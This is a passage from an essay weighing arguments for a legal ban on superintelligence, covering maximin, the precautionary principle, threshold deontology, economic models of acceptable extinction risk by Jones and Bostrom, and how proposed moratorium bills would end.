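The usual objection to maximin is that it leads to absurd choices in ordinary life. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that someone who followed it could never cross a street, because the worst outcome is being hit by a car. In the table, maximin would forbid building superintelligence even if the chance of extinction were one in a trillion and the system would cure every disease. The ban's worst outcome would be just as bad if there were even a tiny chance of extinction from a cause other than AI that only superintelligence could prevent.

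The philosopher John Rawls, who made the principle famous, thought it made sense only when the probabilities are very uncertain, people care little about gains above the best guaranteed minimum, and the other options have outcomes that nobody could accept. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), used these conditions to defend caution about environmental disasters. He added that the outcomes must be realistic, which rules out the one-in-a-trillion case.

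Superintelligence fits some of these conditions better than others. The probabilities are uncertain, and extinction is unacceptable, but whether people care little about the gains depends on their circumstances. A healthy 20-year-old might be happy with the minimum that life without superintelligence guarantees. For someone with a fatal disease, that minimum is an early death, and a cure would matter enormously. To decide whether the condition about gains holds, a legislature would have to consider what people would lose under the ban.

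The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. This eases the burden of proof, because a government can act before the danger is certain. But the government must still consider costs, because the measure has to be cost-effective.

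A stronger version of the principle would ban an activity until somebody proves it safe. Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objected that this version rules out every option, because inaction has risks too. For example, nobody can prove that a world without superintelligence is safe from pandemics. A supporter of the ban could reasonably answer that extinction deserves priority over smaller dangers, but that answer requires comparing how bad the dangers are, and probably how likely they are.

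### A prohibition that can yield

Someone could also defend a ban on moral grounds that don't depend on adding up outcomes. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to give organs to five others, even though more people would survive. Moral theories that include such prohibitions are called deontological. Perhaps it is similarly wrong for a company to expose billions of people to a serious risk of death without their agreement, whatever the company hopes to achieve.

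Few people think a ban on the most capable AI systems should hold no matter what. Under threshold deontology, it holds until the consequences of obeying it would be terrible enough. Suppose a virus is about to kill a billion people, and only a superintelligent system with a 5% chance of killing all 8 billion could stop it. Someone weighing the expected deaths would build the system, since it would kill 400 million people on average. A threshold deontologist who would lift the ban only if at least 2 billion people would otherwise die would not build it. If the virus would kill 3 billion, both would build the system.

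The philosopher Larry Alexander, in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), argued that any such point at which a prohibition gives way is arbitrary. If it were set at 2 billion lives, risking everyone's lives would be wrong with 1,999,999,999 people in danger but right with one more.

The exact number in a speed limit is arbitrary, but whoever sets it can explain why it is near 55 rather than 20 by comparing deaths with journey times. A threshold deontologist, who thinks a rule should hold until the consequences of following it become bad enough, can't explain the threshold that way without admitting that the comparison also matters below it. The threshold could be vague, like the line between a heap and a few grains of sand, but a law would still need someone to decide the unclear cases.

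The prohibition also needs a minimum level of risk below which it doesn't apply. Everyone who drives a car exposes strangers to a tiny risk of death without asking them, and few people think that makes driving wrong. So the theory needs one threshold for how much risk is serious enough to trigger the ban and another for how much good is enough to override it. When the risk is above the first threshold and the good is below the second, officials have a reason not to weigh them against each other. An official could refuse to consider the antibiotics because no plausible number of them would be enough to override the ban, and would have to look at benefits only in extraordinary cases. Schauer's quick look at obvious exceptions works in much the same way.

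### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones modeled how much risk the benefits of AI are worth. In the simplest version, AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People can stop whenever they like and keep what they have gained, so the problem is to decide how long they should continue.

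The answer depends on how quickly people tire of getting richer. Jones measured a person's well-being in a year with the utility function

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here c is consumption, with today's level set to 1, and death has a utility of zero. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value and how much people dislike risk. The constant ū sets the value of being alive, and Jones chose it so that a year of life today is worth about six times a year's consumption.

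If γ is 2, the function becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Well-being is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never more than 7 however rich people become. If γ is 1, the function is 6 + ln c, which rises without limit, though more and more slowly.

People should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth another year's risk. With growth of g and a yearly risk of δ, this happens when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

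where u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption. The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. If γ is 1, the condition is 6 + ln c = 10. Consumption then rises about 55-fold over 40 years, and the chance that everyone dies along the way is about 33%. If γ is 2, the condition is 7c − 1 = 10. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a total risk of about 4%.

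The yearly risk matters just as much. If it doubles from 1% to 2%, the right-hand side falls to 5, which is below today's value of 6. Even if γ is 1, the best period of AI use then falls from 40 years to zero.

Jones also considered AI that helps people live longer. To see why this matters, suppose that AI raises yearly growth from 2% to 10% and carries a one-time risk of extinction. Each person has a 1% chance of dying in any year, so life expectancy is 100 years. People value next year's well-being 1% less than this year's.

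If γ is 2, a person's expected lifetime well-being without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. With AI, if all goes well, it is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342. The risk is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325/342, or about 5%. Even infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350, which would justify a risk of up to about 7%.

Now suppose that AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy rises to 200 years. Lifetime well-being with AI becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458, and the highest acceptable risk rises to 29%.

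| γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer | Highest acceptable risk if it also doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 59% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% |

Longer lives change the answer so much because extra wealth is worth less and less to people who are already rich, while an extra year of life is worth about as much as any other year. If γ is 2, every risk in Amodei's range of 10% to 25% is too high for AI that only makes people richer, but acceptable for AI that also doubles life expectancy. Deciding whether to ban superintelligence on these grounds would therefore require predicting whether it would cure aging, which is about as hard as predicting whether it would kill everyone.

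The calculation counts only people alive today. Anyone who cares about the many generations that extinction would prevent should accept much less risk. The calculation also treats the risk as fixed, although researchers might be able to reduce it.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk could be justified even without counting future generations. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per head. Jones's argument supports much more safety research, but it doesn't require a ban.

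Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread fear of the technology, compares developing it to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Suppose people alive today can expect to live 40 more years without superintelligence, but about 1,400 if it gives everyone the death rate of a healthy young adult. Considering only their own life expectancy, they should accept any risk of being killed by it below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

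That figure compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. A temporary halt does much better than a permanent ban. Suppose the risk is 20% today. Building the system now gives people 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years on average. If they wait ten years, about 7% of them die first. The rest get ten more years and then face whatever risk remains, so waiting is better if it reduces the risk below about 15%. Bostrom's own models often favor moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

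In these models, a permanent ban looks good only if the risk will stay high forever or future generations count for a great deal. But the inputs are guesses, and a critic of weighing could fairly say that a method whose answer ranges from 2% to 97% gives a legislature little guidance. Still, the legislature has to do something, and the models at least show which guesses matter most.

### How a ban ends

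A legislature can pass a ban without weighing its costs and still weigh them when deciding whether to lift it. The American pause would instead end once the new department had enough staff and clear rules, which officials could check without considering how useful or dangerous AI was. But this condition is easy to manipulate. A president who wanted to resume AI development could quickly fill the department with people who would write lenient rules, and one who opposed it could leave a few jobs empty for years.

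After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public. If the department's rules allowed it to approve a riskier model because the model was more useful, the pause would only have postponed the balancing test.

Sanders has also proposed a condition that explicitly includes benefits. A bill he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes a law that "ensures the safety and prosperity of the American people" and expressly ends the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Congress might have to trade some safety for prosperity when it writes that law.

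A draft of the bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes a 2025 public statement with a different condition. The signatories wanted superintelligence prohibited until most scientists agreed that people could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Even if scientists agreed that the chance of extinction had fallen to one in 1,000, that would still mean an average of 8 million deaths, and somebody would have to decide whether that chance was "safe". Voters asked for their support would consider what they might gain, so the public would weigh those gains against the risk.

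Exemptions can also involve considering benefits. Casar has emphasized that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and hopes the technology will lead to "medical breakthroughs". If the sponsors exempted smaller models partly for that reason, they considered benefits when setting the threshold, but nobody would have to consider them when applying it. An exemption for medical models above 10^25 operations would instead require an official to examine each model and perhaps judge how medically useful it is.

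ControlAI's draft statute separates its ban on superintelligence from its lesser restrictions. For the charge of intentionally developing superintelligence, it explicitly rules out the defence that the work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind". But the charge of recklessness depends partly on what a reasonable person would have done, so a defendant could argue that a reasonable person would take a small risk for a very large benefit.

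The draft also requires the government to prescribe precautions for developers, and the burden of each must be proportionate to the risk that a developer's work will improve a dangerous skill. Before ordering a company to stop an activity in an emergency, the minister must consider how severe and imminent the risk is, how the order would affect the company's lawful activities, and whether a milder measure would work. Each order lasts up to six months, and the minister can renew it only after reassessing the danger, whereas the ban itself has no such review and no end date.

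An end date would make Parliament reconsider the ban even if nobody had campaigned to repeal it. If the ban expired after five years, the members deciding whether to renew it would know more about the danger and about what other countries had gained or suffered without a ban. They would find it hard to ignore the benefits, especially if voters could see them abroad. A supporter who believes no benefit could justify the risk should therefore want the ban to continue until Parliament votes to end it, because a divided Parliament would then leave it in place.
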